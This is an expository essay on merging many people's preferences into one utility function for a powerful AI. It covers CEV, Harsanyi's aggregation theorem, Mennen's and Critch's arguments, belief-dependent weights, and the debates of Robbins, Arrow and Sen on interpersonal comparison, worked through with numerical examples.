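# Combining everyone's preferences into one utility function: whose wishes weigh how much, and whether gains for all can replace dividing a fixed pie

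## What would it mean to give an AI one utility function for all of humanity?

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining what many people want into one ranking of their options. An election does this roughly, and so does a government when it decides to build a road that helps one town and harms another. Research on very powerful AI raises the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose an AI could reshape much of the world and its builders wanted it to act for everyone. One proposal is to write each person's preferences as a utility function, merge these billions of functions into one, and have the AI choose the option that scores highest.

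Decision theorists use "utility" to mean a set of numbers that summarises a person's choices. This is narrower than the everyday sense of usefulness, or the amount of pleasure the word often meant in older economics. Much of the dispute about merging preferences arises because these numbers contain so little information.

### Utility functions and gambles

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the basic constraint is that a person prefers whichever of two outcomes has the higher number and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. This constraint alone fixes only the order of the numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

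Gambles narrow the choice of numbers. A gamble yields one of several outcomes, each with a known probability. If the tea drinker can choose between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise, she takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and the coffee when it is close to 0. At some value in between, she has no preference. If that value is 0.7, coffee lies seven tenths of the way from water to tea, so with water at 0 and tea at 1, coffee must be at 0.7.

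In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never run in a circle. The third condition, independence, requires that adding the same chance of some further prospect to two gambles does not change which of them is better, in the wording of *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The fourth is continuity. If one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle one, and some other mixture loses to it. For a person who meets all four, there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

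*EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)*

Here *x₁* to *xₙ* are the possible outcomes and *p₁* to *pₙ* their probabilities.

The result does not fix the zero or the unit of a person's utility scale. Multiplying all of a person's numbers by a positive constant *a* and adding any constant *b* changes every gamble's expected utility from *EU* to *a·EU + b*, but keeps the gambles in the same order. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings but not how warm it is. Rescaling preserves only the relative distances within one person's preferences (coffee remains seven tenths of the way up). Saying that someone's utility is 5 therefore gives no information about her, and saying that it is higher than her neighbour's gives no information about the two of them, unless both are on a common scale.

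### Pareto improvements and the smallest case of the weighting problem

Some judgements about a group don't require measuring everyone's preferences on a common scale. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off. Checking this requires only each person's own ranking of the outcomes. Once no such improvements remain, the group has reached its Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Few people would defend an AI that could reach the frontier but stopped short of it. However, the frontier usually contains many outcomes, which differ in who does well.

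Suppose Ana and Ben each rank three outcomes. Ana likes the first best and the third least, and Ben has the opposite order. On a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, both rate the second 0.6.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Plain sum | Ben's numbers × 3 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **3** |

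All three outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, because moving from any one to another leaves either Ana or Ben worse off. Pareto reasoning therefore can't rank them, but it does rule out one compromise, a coin toss between the two favourites. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them and the middle outcome is worth 0.6 to each, so both would prefer the middle outcome.

Adding Ana's and Ben's numbers gives a group utility function. The middle outcome has the highest sum, 1.2 against 1 for either favourite, so an AI with this function would choose it. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 gives 0, 1.8 and 3, and changes none of his choices. For example, he is still indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of his favourite and a 40% chance of Ana's, since 60% of 3 is 1.8. But Ben's favourite now has the highest sum, 3 against 2.4 for the middle outcome, so the AI would choose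 that instead.

The multiplier of 3 acted as a weight on Ben. With Ana's numbers held fixed, the middle outcome wins for any weight on Ben between two thirds and one and a half. Above that range Ben gets his favourite, and below it Ana gets hers. (Adding a constant to Ben's numbers doesn't change the winner, because it raises all three sums by the same amount.) Neither Ana's choices nor Ben's determine the right weight. Even the first version of the table depends on a decision to set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Such a rule is called a normalisation, and someone has to defend it. An AI's designers face the same problem when they add up eight billion utility functions, with far more outcomes at stake.

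### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of an AI that takes its goals from everyone alive is older than the current generation of AI systems. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; 2004) proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want under better conditions for forming its wishes. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the machine's goals.

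He starts from the difference between a decision and what he calls a volition. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Someone who gives Fred box A has respected his decision but has not helped him. CEV applies this distinction to harder cases. The AI would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". It would also consider the kind of person each of them wishes to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, then it is not part of his volition. Lastly, the AI would model people as having "grown up farther together", including their influence on one another, because a person who thinks alone in a padded cell may reach conclusions they would not reach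 in company.

Yudkowsky expected these estimates to be uncertain and named three problems they can have. An extrapolation has *spread* when it points to several possible wishes, *muddle* when the wishes contradict one another, and *distance* when the person's present self would find the result hard to understand.

He rejected simple majority voting as a way to combine different people's extrapolated wishes. He wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, and that vague or distant wishes should lose force faster when they call for action than when they call for a halt. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our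 remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI is supposed to leave the matter open, because a forced answer would not tell us what humanity wants. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want that, but stay out of pizza toppings, on which people would go on disagreeing. If wishes cohered on no subject, the article says, that would be a sign that the designers had defined extrapolation badly and should reconsider, though not a dozen times. Yudkowsky accepted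 that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. He would allow a small search over how far to extrapolate and in what order to take the steps, after which the project should fail visibly and safely.

He had two reasons to expect better than that. Many disagreements rest on factual errors, which more knowledge would remove. Mutual hatreds also cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everybody add up. These are conjectures, and no one has been able to test them on extrapolated minds.

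Later summaries tend to overstate the standing of the rules about strength and vetoes. In the same 2004 text, Yudkowsky reclassified them as optional features of a world people might like to live in. He had come to see CEV as a starting procedure for working out what arrangement humanity would want next, which might be a constitution or a different machine altogether. A starting procedure that required broad compromise would be very hard to replace, because replacing it would also require broad compromise. The rules might still be part of the starting procedure, but only if they did not obstruct a move to better rules.

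### From CEV to a merged utility function

CEV is not a sum of utilities. Yudkowsky remarked that human psychology does not work by utility functions, so the formalism misdescribes people to some degree. A group utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, however trivial the difference, whereas CEV deliberately leaves many questions unanswered. He also guessed that people would want CEV to settle for results that are good enough, as a kind of emergency first aid, and leave the rest to them. A plain sum also has no counterpart to CEV's lower bar for vetoes, because it scores where the world ends up, regardless of whether the AI got there by acting or by holding back, unless people's own preferences include that difference.

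Even so, the problem with Ben's numbers reappears in CEV. If the AI multiplied the number of people on each side by the average strength of their wishes, the 10% would prevail over the 60% only if they cared more than six times as much per person. Yudkowsky mentioned stronger emotions and more settled philosophy as signs of strength, but he gave no scale for comparing the strength of one person's wishes with another's.

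CEV is also no longer a plan for the first very powerful AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky discussed it as the task for a superintelligence that his own side would build before anyone else built a dangerous one. Arbital presents it as a possible goal for a second system, one that a project's members could agree in advance to attempt later. The first system should have a limited task, because CEV is open-ended and its goal is very complicated, so nobody is likely to get it right at the first try. In a signed note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

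Alex Mennen developed the version with utility functions in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (2013). He began from the claim that a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for one whose goals are good for humanity, would have to aggregate everyone's preferences into one utility function. The obvious method, he wrote, is to agree on a way to normalise each person's function and then add them up. He knew that many readers disliked the idea, and he answered them with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about which ways of merging preferences a consistent AI can use. He also warned that twice as much utility need not match anyone's intuition of twice as much good.

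Mennen assumed that every person meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but real people often do not. Arbital describes someone who picks onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, a pattern that behavioural economists have produced in experiments. No utility function fits her, because the number for onions would have to be higher than itself. One reader of Mennen's essay supposed that extrapolation would come first and leave everyone with consistent preferences. Extrapolation would then supply the utility functions, and the merger would combine them. That is a lot to expect of extrapolation, which Yudkowsky himself says may give several answers for one person, or contradictory ones.

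Two separate disputes follow. The first is about how much each person counts. The imagined claimants in a comment under the Arbital article include Alice, who wants equal weight for every living person, and Carol, who is rich and wants weight in proportion to present influence. Each has an argument, and choosing between them means choosing multipliers like the 3 applied to Ben.

The other dispute is about whether the multipliers will matter much. A very powerful AI might produce so much that nearly everyone could have nearly everything they want. Suppose it could offer Ana and Ben a fourth outcome worth 0.95 to each, while their favourites stayed at 1. The AI would choose that outcome for any weight on Ben between about 1/19 and 19, so people who disagreed sharply about the weight could still agree on what the AI should do. Whether such an outcome exists depends on what Ana and Ben want.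 The same commenter thought that growth would remove the conflict to the extent that people want happy, normal lives. But many people also care how the rest of the world goes, and if Ana wants a forest left standing everywhere that Ben wants a city, extra wealth does not by itself produce an outcome worth 0.95 to both.

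## Why does combining utilities lead to a weighted sum?

Adding Ana's and Ben's utilities is one way to combine them. An AI could also multiply people's utilities, consider only whoever does worst, or give each person more say on some subjects than on others. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that chooses consistently among gambles and respects its members' shared judgements must add their utilities, though it may give each person a different weight.

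### A proof for two people

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used three premises. Each person's preferences among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The group's preferences meet the same conditions. And whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too, a requirement that economists call Pareto indifference. It follows that the group function has the form

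*W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c*

Here *U₁* to *Uₙ* are the people's utility functions, *w₁* to *wₙ* are their weights, and *c* is a constant that never affects a choice. The "group" can be a committee, a government or an AI. Harsanyi was thinking of a person who sets private interests aside and judges from a moral point of view.

This short proof for two people follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, with different examples. Ana's and Ben's utilities each range from 0 to 1, and (0.6, 0.8) stands for an outcome worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.8 to Ben. The group's utility is *W*, with its scale set so that *W*(0, 0) = 0. We want to find *W*(0.6, 0.8).

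Start with two gambles on a fair coin. In one of them, heads gives (0.6, 0.8) and tails gives (0, 0), so Ana and Ben do well or badly together. In the other, heads gives (0.6, 0) and tails gives (0, 0.8), so exactly one of them does well. Ana has a half chance of 0.6 either way, and Ben has a half chance of 0.8 either way. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so the group must be indifferent as well. Since the group maximises expected utility, this means that

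*½W(0.6, 0.8) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(0.6, 0) + ½W(0, 0.8)*

*W*(0, 0) is zero, so multiplying both sides by 2 gives *W*(0.6, 0.8) = *W*(0.6, 0) + *W*(0, 0.8). The group's utility for what happens to both people is the sum of its utilities for what happens to each alone.

Next, compare (0.6, 0) for certain with a 60% chance of (1, 0) and a 40% chance of (0, 0). Ana is indifferent, because that is what a utility of 0.6 means on her scale. Ben gets 0 in every case. The group must therefore be indifferent too, and *W*(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × *W*(1, 0). Now *W*(1, 0) is just a number, the group's utility for moving Ana from her worst outcome to her best while Ben stays at his worst. Call it *w₁*. The same reasoning gives *W*(0, 0.8) = 0.8*w₂*, so

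*W(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂*

The argument doesn't depend on the values 0.6 and 0.8. The utilities are added because the expected utility of a gamble is a sum, and Pareto indifference requires the group to value a gamble where either Ana or Ben gains, with equal chances, the same as one where both gain or neither does, also with equal chances.

The proof assumes that any utility level for Ana can occur with any utility level for Ben, so that outcomes such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) exist. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades and, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, made it explicit only in 1992. Later authors used linear algebra to prove the theorem without the assumption, but more than one set of weights may fit when it is dropped.

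### How little the theorem fixes about the weights

Harsanyi's premises do not guarantee that the weights are positive. Suppose the group's utility function is minus Ana's, so that the group's preferences are the reverse of hers. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, then Ana is, and so is the group, as one premise requires, and the other two premises also hold.

A stronger Pareto condition removes such cases. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows that no weight is negative if the group always finds *A* at least as good as *B* when every person does. If the group also strictly prefers *A* whenever somebody strictly prefers it and nobody prefers *B*, every weight is positive. This stronger requirement, strong Pareto, means the group must approve of every Pareto improvement, including improvements in people's prospects under a gamble.

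The weights may also not be unique. If Ana has a twin with the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 on the pair produce the same group function as weights of 2 and 0. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, cite a condition called Independent Prospects that rules this out. It requires that, for each person, there is a pair of gambles that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. Ana and her twin violate this condition because whenever one is indifferent, so is the other. When the condition holds, only one set of weights fits the group's preferences, apart from multiplying all of them by the same positive number.

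The weights are unique only once the group's preferences and its members' utility functions are fixed. The premises allow many different group preferences. For example, an AI that weighs Ana a thousand times more than Ben satisfies strong Pareto, and so does one that does the reverse. The weights also depend on how each utility function is scaled. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, we have to divide his weight by 3 to describe the same AI.

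The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights could even depend on the utility functions being added. The theorem takes one set of people with one set of preferences and shows that some weights exist. If Ben changed his mind about opera, a group could give him a new weight without violating any of the premises. d'Aspremont and Mongin answered by asking for a single rule that covers every permissible choice of numbers for people's utilities, with the same weights throughout. To make the weights equal they added anonymity, the condition that exchanging two people's utility levels leaves the group indifferent. But that exchange presupposes a common scale, which their choices do not supply. (Whether the numbers measure how well off anyone is, as opposed to what they would choose, is a separate question.)

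The theorem also doesn't give an AI's designers a method for computing anything. In the comments under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, readers discussed a simulated parliament in which delegates for different people or moral theories bargain over each decision. If the parliament's decision is Pareto optimal, it also maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but the delegates need not have used those weights to reach it. One commenter compared calling the parliament a weighted sum to saying that any computation whose output is an integer above 1 is really a multiplication of primes.

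### Mennen's argument from unanimity

Mennen adapted the premises to an AI. He kept the requirement that every person and the AI maximise expected utility, but replaced Pareto indifference with a condition that is harder to reject: if every person prefers *A* to *B*, the AI must too. He also assumed that there is at least one pair of options for which every person prefers the same one.

These assumptions restore Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *A* and *B*, but the AI prefers *B*. Take two other options, *C* and *D*, where everyone prefers *C* to *D*. Mix a tiny chance of *C* into *A*, and the same chance of *D* into *B*. Everyone prefers the mixture containing *A*, so the AI must prefer it too. But if the chance is small enough, the continuity condition implies that the AI still prefers the mixture containing *B*. The AI would then have to prefer each mixture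 to the other, which is impossible.

The argument also explains why an AI should not have strong tastes of its own about things nobody else cares about. If it values purple sunsets for their own sake, it will sometimes give up a little of what everybody wants to get one. Mennen concluded that any AI whose utility function is not a linear combination of people's utilities can make a choice that is bad for all of them.

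In an example from one of his readers, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150, so both prefer the breast cancer cure. If the AI gives extra say to the people whom a disease mainly affects, it might double Alice's number for breast cancer and Bob's for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI picks the cure that both of them ranked second. The theorem requires each person's weight to be the same on every subject, even on subjects that affect that person most. Alice's stronger interest in breast cancer is already part of her utility function.

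Mennen used the argument mainly against adding a separate term for equality to the AI's goals. Some readers thought he was claiming too much, and one asked how often an AI would face a choice in which its rule went against everyone's preferences, and how much harm that would do. The reply was that anyone who built such an AI would want to add an exception telling it to take any option that is best for everyone. That is surely an improvement, but an AI with only this exception added would no longer maximise any utility function. Another reader said that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should be asked which premise they reject. People have most often rejected the premise that the group must maximise expected utility.

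### Must the group maximise expected utility?

We can drop part of this premise without losing much. A group might reasonably decline to rank some pairs of options. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) allows both the individuals and the group to leave some comparisons open. The result is a set of weighted sums instead of one. Such a set is usually read to mean that the group prefers *A* to *B* only if *A* scores higher on every sum, and leaves the comparison open if the sums disagree. This is closer to CEV than a single sum is.

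Dropping independence matters more. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group could reasonably violate it for the sake of fairness. Suppose there is one kidney for transplant, and Ana and Ben need it equally. With equal weights, *W* is 1 whoever receives it, so a fair coin toss between them is also worth 1. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives each of them a chance. A weighted sum can't rank the toss above both outcomes, because it values the toss at their average. If the weights differ at all, the toss scores lower than giving the kidney to the person with the larger weight. A commenter on Mennen's essay made the same point about six people and one slice of pie. If one of them likes pie slightly more than the others do, rolling a die scores lower than giving that person the slice.

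A good reply, though it doesn't cover every case, is that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over, and the AI can record it as one. Suppose Ana and Ben each value losing a fair toss at 0.1 and being passed over at 0. The toss now scores 1.1 and a direct award scores 1, so a weighted sum recommends the toss. This works only if the people concerned care how the kidney was allocated. If only an onlooker cares, that preference enters the sum with the onlooker's weight, which may be too small to matter. However, a group that prefers tossing for its own sake has a problem too. When the coin comes down for Ana, the group can again either give her the kidney or toss once more. Unless it takes account of the earlier toss, it will keep tossing.

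Abandoning expected utility can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose an AI maximizes the lowest expected utility anyone has in each choice it faces. One person values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 4, and another values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI will have to choose either between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third, with equal probability. It picks the second either way, so each person's expected utility is 1. An AI that maximizes the sum of utilities would pick the first outcome in one case and the third in the other, so each person's expected utility would be 2. Before knowing which choice will come up, both people would prefer the AI that maximizes the sum.

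The commenter who gave this example suspected that Harsanyi's conclusion would hold without any assumption about the group's rationality, as long as no other rule gave everyone higher expected utility. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a similar result about policies, which are complete plans for what a machine does after anything it might observe. If the machine can choose randomly between policies at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with no negative weights. So an AI's designers have a reason to care about weighted sums even if they think a group doesn't need a utility function.

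But the weights may not single out one policy, as another commenter's example showed. One agent values turning 90% of the universe into paperclips at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Another values staples the same way. If they fight for control, each has a 30% chance of winning. They might prefer to build one AI together, but to leave neither worse off, it has to give each at least a 30% chance of getting what it wants. An AI guaranteed to make only one of the two products would fail this test, because the other agent would get 0. A fair lottery between paperclips and staples would be worth 0.5 to each agent, compared with 0.3 from fighting.

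No weights make an AI prefer that lottery. If paperclips have probability *p*, the weighted sum is *pw₁* + (1 − *p*)*w₂*. With unequal weights, this is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, and with equal weights, the AI is indifferent between the fair lottery and giving one agent everything. The same problem arises wherever a stretch of the Pareto frontier is flat, because any weights that favor the stretch give every point on it the same sum. Critch listed this among the limits of his result, since some of those points may leave a party worse off than having no agreement. He suggested altering people's utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

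Some readers rejected the requirement that nobody end up worse off. A kidnapper loses something when his victim goes free, but few people would count that against freeing her. The commenter who had raised the example answered that merging preferences may be about cooperation as much as altruism. People who expect to lose from an AI have a reason to shut the project down, even if they learn only later, from studying the design, that they will lose.

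The discussion also produced a simple solution, which one participant attributed to Yudkowsky. The agents toss the coin first, and the result decides whether they build an AI that maximises only paperclips or one that maximises only staples. Either AI maximises expected utility, and before the toss each agent has a 50% chance of getting the AI it prefers. The agents could reach any other point on the frontier with a suitably weighted coin. The commenter who gave the example agreed that this works, but objected that the agents have to find the right lottery themselves and that the AI carries out the result without embodying their joint preferences. In this view, joint preferences that need a coin toss to implement them are not von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, though another participant asked what a joint preference was supposed to be.

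The coin flip seems good enough for building an AI, because the agents need only a procedure that both will accept, and the machine does not have to share their reasons for accepting it. But the example does refute the stronger claim that a group's way of reaching agreement must itself maximise expected utility. In practice, somebody also has to make the result binding, because once the coin has come down heads, the agent that wants staples can expect nothing from keeping the agreement and might still have a chance if it fought.

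### When people disagree about the facts

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. That is reasonable for coin flips, but a powerful AI would have to make choices that depend on questions about which people's expectations differ widely, such as whether a new medicine is safe or a ceasefire will hold. Harsanyi's theorem does not fully hold when people assign different probabilities.

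Suppose Ana gives some event a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.3. In a choice that affects only Ana, she can have a utility of 0.6 for certain, or a gamble that gives her 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. She prefers the gamble, because she thinks it is worth 0.9. Ben is unaffected, so a group that satisfies strong Pareto must prefer the gamble too. If the same choice affects only Ben, he prefers the certain 0.6, because he thinks the gamble is worth 0.3, and the group must agree with him. But a group that maximises expected utility has a single probability for the event, which would have to be above 0.6 to match Ana's preference and below 0.6 to match Ben's. The group can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of them no weight, which violates strong Pareto.

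Mongin proved a general version of this in 1995, using Leonard Savage's theory, in which people's choices reveal their probabilities as well as their utilities. When people's beliefs and tastes are varied enough, a group that maximises expected utility and defers to unanimous preferences has to adopt the preferences of one member. Even that is impossible under strong Pareto, which requires the group to prefer any option that some members prefer and none oppose. This is much more restrictive than Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, where the same two requirements allowed any set of positive weights.

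In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler questioned whether a group should always defer to unanimity. They imagined two men who agree to fight a duel because each is almost certain that he will win, though at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Economists now call this spurious unanimity, meaning that people want the same thing for reasons that cannot all be right. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that the group should follow unanimous preferences only in choices where everybody agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group function is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities. With equal weights on Ana's and Ben's beliefs, the group would give the event a probability of 0.6.

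One reply to Mennen's essay went further, arguing that a very capable AI could estimate probabilities better than any person, so the test should be what people would unanimously prefer if they had the AI's estimates. Everyone would then share a single set of beliefs, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. But this presupposes an AI that people already trust, and people deciding today whether to build one together have only their own beliefs to go on.

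Critch imagined two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI or race to build their own. He asked which policies would be Pareto optimal when each nation judges them by its own beliefs. He kept this version of unanimity but dropped the requirement that the weights stay fixed.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, even though it makes the division depend on a colour that neither cares about.

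No robot with fixed weights would carry it out. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If she has between one third and two thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and if she has more than two thirds, it gives her the whole cake. In each range it does the same thing regardless of the colour. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but the person with less weight still could not expect more than 20.

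The weights therefore have to change as evidence comes in, and it is possible to say by how much. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises *w₁* times Ana's expected utility plus *w₂* times Ben's, with each expectation taken over that person's own beliefs. Ana's expectation is itself a sum over everything the machine might observe. Each observation contributes its probability, according to Ana, multiplied by what she would expect after it. When an observation *o* has been made, the machine should therefore maximise

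*w₁P₁(o) × (Ana's expected utility given o) + w₂P₂(o) × (Ben's expected utility given o)*

Here *P₁(o)* and *P₂(o)* are the probabilities that Ana and Ben assigned to *o* in advance. The formula multiplies each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what happened. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and we get Harsanyi's formula again.

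Ana gave the event a probability of 0.9, and Ben gave it 0.3. If they start with equal weights of 0.5 and the event happens, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, gives 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. If the event does not happen, the weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the same division gives 0.125 for Ana and 0.875 for Ben.

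| | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| It does not happen | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| What each expects their own weight to be | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

The last row shows why both would agree to this in advance. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 0.75 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.125, which averages 0.6875. Ben, using his own probabilities, expects the same average weight for himself. Each expects to gain while the other loses, as people do when they bet. Critch interpreted a Pareto-optimal policy as one that settles such bets until none remain that both parties would want.

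If Ana and Ben disagree in the same way about a second, independent event and it happens too, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After a third, they are about 0.96 and 0.04. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The machine behaves as if it were unsure which of two packages was correct, one containing Ana's beliefs and values and the other containing Ben's. Evidence for Ana's beliefs then counts as evidence for her values. Critch called this interpretation a bit unnatural, since being good at forecasting does not make anyone's wishes more legitimate.

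The result also depends on the demanding assumption that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Ana knows that Ben has seen evidence she has not, she should revise her own view before any bet. Critch suggested that she might give up some weight in exchange for his information. People might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, a problem Critch left to later work.

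Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, presented the result as a contribution to designing contracts and treaties as well as robots. They noted that agreements that openly settle bets might appeal more to both sides, if both are still willing to uphold them afterwards. They published a further paper on the subject with Nishant Desai in 2018. Differences in patience cause similar trouble. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), consistently merging the aims of people with different time preferences requires rewards that depend on past events as well as the present situation.

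The proviso about upholding the agreement is serious because whoever loses may want to break it. Suppose the event happens and Ben's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25. He had given the event a 30% chance, so agreeing was not an obvious mistake. But he agreed because he might gain weight, and now that he can't, he would be better off with the old weights. In the cake example, the loser gets nothing at all. A loser who could interfere with the machine would have a reason to do so, just like the agent that wanted staples after the coin came down heads.

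The agreement is even less convincing if one takes spurious unanimity seriously. Let *q* be the true probability that the cake looks red. Betting gives Alice 30*q* on average, which beats her 20 from half a cake only if *q* is above two thirds. Bob's average beats 20 only if *q* is below one third. For any *q*, the bet is worse than an equal split for at least one of them, so both can expect to gain only because they disagree about *q*. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average.

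Whether this counts against Critch's policy depends on the policy's purpose. Nations that would otherwise race each other must find a shared AI attractive by their own judgment, and a bet that each expects to win may persuade them to sign. The policy is much harder to defend as a way of acting for eight billion people, most of whom would never have agreed to any bet. Over time, it would shift weight towards those who started with better information.

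## Can one person's utility be measured against another's?

Ana and Ben could agree that each should have a weight of 1, but this doesn't determine how much each person's wishes count until their utilities are on a common scale. They need an interpersonal comparison to set that scale, meaning a claim that one of them gains or loses more than the other.

Watching Ana and Ben choose won't give us a common scale for their utilities, since tripling Ben's numbers changes none of his choices. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes two kinds of comparison. We can compare levels, saying that Ana is as well off in one outcome as Ben is in another, or differences, saying that Ana gains as much from one change as Ben does from another. To rank options by total utility, we only need to compare differences, since adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which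 option has the highest total.

### Robbins, Arrow and Sen

Economists in the early twentieth century often defended redistribution by arguing that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Lionel Robbins attacked this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that we can observe what Ana prefers and how much she would pay for it, but no observation could settle whether she gets more satisfaction than Ben from the same income. In his view, claiming that she does adds a value judgement to the science. Narens and Luce (1983) quote an earlier economist, the Victorian William Stanley Jevons, who also saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds.

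In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on how a group can combine its members' preferences without comparing their utilities. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions follow the preferences of one fixed person, called a dictator.

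Majority voting can fail to settle a choice when we know only how people rank the options. Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose what to build on a piece of land. Ana ranks a park first, then a school, then a clinic. Ben's order is school, clinic, park, and Chloe's is clinic, park, school. Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park, so every option loses to another. If Ben badly needed the school and the others barely cared, we might choose the school. But Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, and Arrow held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* suggests that the theorem may show the limits of judging social welfare from preference orderings alone.

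Amartya Sen asked in 1970 what happens when the rule receives more information. Knowing each person's utilities for gambles makes no difference if each person's utility is still measured on a separate scale. Adding utilities satisfies the other conditions if the rule can compare the size of one person's gains and losses with another's. Giving priority to whoever is worst off also satisfies them if the rule can compare how well off people are. Sen assumed that such comparisons were available and worked out what follows. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, repeat a common complaint that this leaves open when the comparisons are justified.

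### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen also doubted Harsanyi's claim that his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason why they should also measure how well someone's life goes.

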